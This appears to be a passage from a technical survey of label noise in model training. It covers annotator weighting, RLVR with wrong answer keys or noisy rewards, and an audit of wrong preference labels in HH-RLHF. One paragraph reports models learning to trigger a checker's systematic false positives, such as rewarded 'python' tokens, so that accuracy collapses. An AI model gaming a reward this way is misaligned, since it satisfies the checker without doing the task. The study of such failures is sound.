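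In a simulation with two possible answers, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time, so 63% of the labels were wrong. The largest model, with 780 million parameters, scored 26.3% after ordinary training, 76.5% with REALM and 77.8% with correct labels. The labels alone cannot show which annotators are reliable here, because they would look the same if the two poor annotators were the good ones and every correct answer were reversed. REALM therefore presumably relies on what the model knew before fine-tuning. If the model shared the poor annotators' misconceptions, REALM could treat the wrong annotators as reliable.

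The β values must also adapt quickly, before the model learns the errors. On the same task, the 250-million-parameter model trained with REALM scored 65.7% with a high learning rate for β. With a lower rate it scored 41.9%, which was worse than with ordinary training.

REALM needs a fixed set of labels, so it does not work on free-text advice like GPT-4o's. It also needs annotators who differ in reliability, which rules out a dataset like Laya's, where one language model wrote every label.

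## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys and preference labels

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate whatever answer the label gives. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program rewards those that match the answer key. The model can therefore learn a wrong answer from a wrong key only if it sometimes produces that answer.

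### One problem with a wrong key

Take GSM8K's apple problem, where the correct answer is 240 but the key has 150. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times. An attempt gets a reward r of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

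Suppose that six of eight attempts end in 240 and two end in 150.

| Final answer | Attempts | Advantage if the key is 240 | Advantage if the key is 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 6 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 150 | 2 | −1.73 | +1.73 |

With the wrong key, training penalises every correct attempt and rewards every wrong one. Each wrong attempt also affects the update three times as strongly as each correct one, because fewer attempts are rewarded. If no attempt had ended in 150, all eight rewards would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

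### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Several papers in 2025 reported that models improve even when the rewards are mostly or entirely wrong. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
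|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The training set with incorrect labels contained only the problems where the model's most common answer was marked wrong, and it used that answer as the label.

Training with coin-toss rewards or incorrect labels almost never improved Llama and OLMo models. Even Qwen models gained much less on AIME 2025, a competition held after their training data was collected. On that test, rewards not based on the correct answer changed their accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

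Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Qwen often reasons by writing Python code without running it, and its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did so, compared with 28.0% otherwise. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers that used code this way from 65% to over 90%. In a later version of the paper, they trace this to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can make random rewards favour tokens that are already likely. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, whereas one at 0.9 is effectively unlimited, because its cap of 1.08 is higher than any probability can be.

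*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to test problems in Qwen's pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause still unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

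### Correct answers among the "incorrect" labels

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that the earlier findings are invalid because many of the "incorrect" labels were correct. They checked 20 of the labels Shao and colleagues used and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

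They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a checking program and GPT-5 to find labels that matched any of these answers. They removed the matches, which made up 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. In a final manual check of 100 examples, they found no mistakes by the GPT-5 judge.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct labels. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two other sets of competition problems. The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

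The hidden correct labels explain only part of the earlier result. Shao and colleagues had found a five-point gap between training on incorrect and correct labels, and removing the hidden correct ones widened it by about four points. But those labels can't explain the 13.8-point gain from the box reward, or any gain from the coin toss, which uses no labels. Zhu and Kang's random test instead used random numbers as the answer key, which left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

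Their results at intermediate noise rates matter more for ordinary datasets. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by an average of 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. The answers also became shorter. On AIME, they averaged 1,343 tokens after training on clean data and 932 after training on entirely wrong data.

The wrong labels came from the model itself, so it could match them easily. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. Zhu and Kang suggest that this high reward discouraged exploration of other solutions. When allowed several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

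They also tested five modified versions of GRPO with half the labels wrong. Some changed the clipping, some skipped problems on which every attempt got the same reward, and one corrected the rewards using the true noise rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO trained on the same noisy data.

### Human errors in database queries

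Zhu and Kang then studied mistakes made by people, using BIRD, a dataset of English questions that are each paired with a reference database query that should answer the question. During training, the model writes a query and gets a reward if its result matches that of the reference query. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples and had one person correct each faulty one and another verify the correction. Of the 600 examples, 372 (62%) needed correcting.

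Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The test set had been corrected too, so errors in the test labels can't explain the gap. The algorithm that adjusts for the noise rate again gave no consistent improvement. These results are better evidence about ordinary datasets than the mathematics experiments, which used one model and its own mistakes, though few datasets have so many errors.

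### False positives, false negatives and the direction of learning

A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, and a false negative is a missing reward for a right one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate when such errors stop a model from learning. Their result depends on

J = 1 − (false negative rate) − (false positive rate).

If p is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, its average change during training is

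dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η depends on the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. Wrong answers become rarer if J is above 0 and more common if it is below 0. At exactly 0, the model drifts without improving.

If a checker rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.5 (the 70% of right answers it accepts minus the 20% of wrong ones). The model should then reach the same accuracy as with perfect rewards but take about twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs, deliberately adding errors to the rewards, and confirmed that training starts to make the model worse when J falls below 0.

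Real training runs have a limited number of steps, so slower learning can still lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in this experiment scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, although the two kinds are equally harmful in the theory.

The theory assumes that grading errors occur at random across attempts, but a wrong key misgrades the same answers every time. In the apple problem, the key of 150 rejects every correct answer, so the false negative rate is 100% and J is minus the false positive rate. J is therefore negative if the model sometimes answers 150 and zero if it never does. A dataset with 10% wrong keys may have a J of about 0.9 overall, but the model still learns the wrong answer, or nothing, from those problems.

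Learning from the other problems can partly make up for this. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Reversed rewards go equally to all wrong answers, whereas each of Zhu and Kang's labels rewarded one answer that the model already tended to give. Gupta and Joshi think this difference explains most of the apparent conflict between the studies.

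The worst outcomes come from false positives that a model can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that systematic false negatives affect arithmetic training much as random errors do, but that systematic false positives can make accuracy level off early or collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe one of these experiments, in which the checker wrongly rewarded responses with the trigger "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

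### Correcting the key during training

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. An active label reinforces a wrong answer, while an inactive one wastes the model's attempts because none of them can match it.

Their method, Online Label Refinement, relies on a pattern early in training. For a while, the model's most common answer becomes more accurate at a similar rate on problems with right and wrong labels, presumably because skills learned from the former carry over to the latter. After about five passes through the data, the method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold:

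- The share of attempts giving the most common answer has been rising, with a fitted slope above 0.05 per pass.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has been most common over the whole of training.

Suppose 240 is the most common answer to the apple problem in each of the first five passes, appearing in 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 of the eight attempts. The slope of its share of attempts is 0.0875 per pass, so the method changes the key from 150 to 240.

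Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. They replaced labels either with strings the model was unlikely to write (inactive noise) or with wrong answers it had just produced (active noise). The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8%.

| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with correction | Active, GRPO | Active, with correction |
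|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Active labels did more harm at every rate, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. Correction helped throughout, but the gain varied irregularly, so small differences between rows probably mean little.

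With 50% active noise, selecting low-loss examples, a standard remedy for label noise in classification, lowered accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%. In RLVR, a low loss often means that every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and the model learns nothing from such problems.

Online Label Refinement uses the model to correct its own training labels, so it can replace a correct label with a wrong answer that the model often gives. This was rare in the test with 50% active noise, where over 90% of the answers it selected were correct. The risk is greater on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model's most common answer was wrong on 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

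The supporting theorem also assumes that, at the start, the model is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. Zhu and Kang's mathematics labels violate this assumption because each was the model's most common answer. That answer would match the label, so the method would leave the error in place.

### The audit of HH-RLHF

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains conversations, each with two possible replies and a label recording which one a person preferred. Developers use such labels to train reward models, or to train language models directly with DPO, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

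Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for wrong labels by testing whether similar examples support them. For each example i, they found the 15 conversations with the closest embeddings. They then measured how much showing a language model one neighbour j, with its label, changed the probability of i's label:

Δ = log P(label i | neighbour j, example i) − log P(label i | example i).

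They averaged Δ over the neighbours and compared the result with the neighbours' own averages. Both extremes are suspicious. A very low value means the neighbours make the label look less plausible. A very high value usually means the model initially gave the label such a low probability that almost any example raised it.

This flagged the 450 most extreme of the 8,552 test pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each one with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was objectively wrong. In one flagged conversation, a user who has been drinking says they feel fine to drive. The reply labelled as better suggests a test drive, while the rejected one advises against driving drunk and offers to call a car.

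Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but some of these were in the neighbours. It judged 31.5% of the flagged labels themselves wrong, or about 141, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen labels, so a flagged label was only 1.7 times as likely to be judged wrong as a random one. If 18.4% is the true error rate, the test set has about 1,570 wrong labels, and the flagged pairs include only about 9% of them.

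Song and colleagues repeated the review with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. The table also gives a range for how often three other language models chose the reply marked as rejected in the human label.

| Test pairs | Number | Other models reject the human label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,548 | 35–39% |
| Flagged but cleared by Gemini | 275 | 53–61% |
| Errors according to Gemini | 191 | 73–83% |
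| Errors according to at least two judges | 118 | 79–91% |
| Errors according to all three judges | 38 | 87–95% |

Any two judges agreed on 60% to 68% of the flagged pairs. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to how readily each judge called a label wrong. They acknowledge that all the language models may share the same preferences, so agreement from additional models adds limited support. No humans rechecked the labels.

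### Training on cleaned preferences

The same procedure flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 training pairs, and Gemini identified 3,873 wrong labels among them. After DPO training on the uncleaned data, Qwen3.5-9B favoured the labelled reply in 41% of the mislabelled pairs, compared with 71% of clean ones. It had apparently learned from the rest of the data to prefer the other reply.

Song and colleagues then retrained the model on cleaned data. In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model favours the reply labelled as better. The last column covers the test pairs whose labels Gemini would reverse.

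| Training data | Original test labels | Corrected test labels | The 142 reversed labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| 8,344 flagged pairs deleted | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% |
| 2,890 labels reversed, 974 pairs deleted | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% |

The overall gains are about half a point, and the largest gain in the last column is only five pairs. In a more careful comparison, training continued from a shared checkpoint, five times with the corrected data and five times with the original. Correction added 3.6 points on the 142 reversed labels but only 0.15 points on the full corrected test set. It therefore changed the model's choices on the kind of example that had been mislabelled and hardly affected the rest.

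### Errors in a record of preference

Whether a preference label is wrong depends on what it is meant to record, whereas the answer to the apple problem is 240 whatever an annotator thinks. If the label is meant to record what one rater preferred, only a slip or a misreading makes it wrong. If it is meant to record what most people would prefer, a sincere but unusual choice can also be wrong. If it is meant to record which reply best follows a set of guidelines, it can be wrong even when most raters agree with it.

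Song and colleagues used the last standard. They told the judge to put harmlessness above helpfulness and not to flag a "toss-up" that depends on taste. The drunk-driving label is a clear error by this standard, though the rater may really have preferred that reply. VariErr NLI had the annotators themselves judge which labels were errors, but nobody asked the HH-RLHF raters to reconsider theirs.

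As with LEMON, comparing labels with their neighbours can penalise rare subjects, so Song and colleagues protected about 2,400 unusual prompts from deletion. This doesn't protect unusual opinions about common subjects, such as a preference for blunt medical advice when most raters chose gentler replies. Such a label would differ from its neighbours just as a mistake would.

Reversing labels on a model's advice therefore risks replacing people's preferences with the model's. The judge corrected both the training and the test labels, so part of any gain on the corrected test could reflect closer agreement with the judge. That was not the main source of the improvement in the retraining experiment, since 48 of the 50 additional correct choices were on pairs whose labels had not changed. To find out which disputed labels misrepresent what people want, someone would have to show the pairs to new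 raters, and preferably to the original ones as well.
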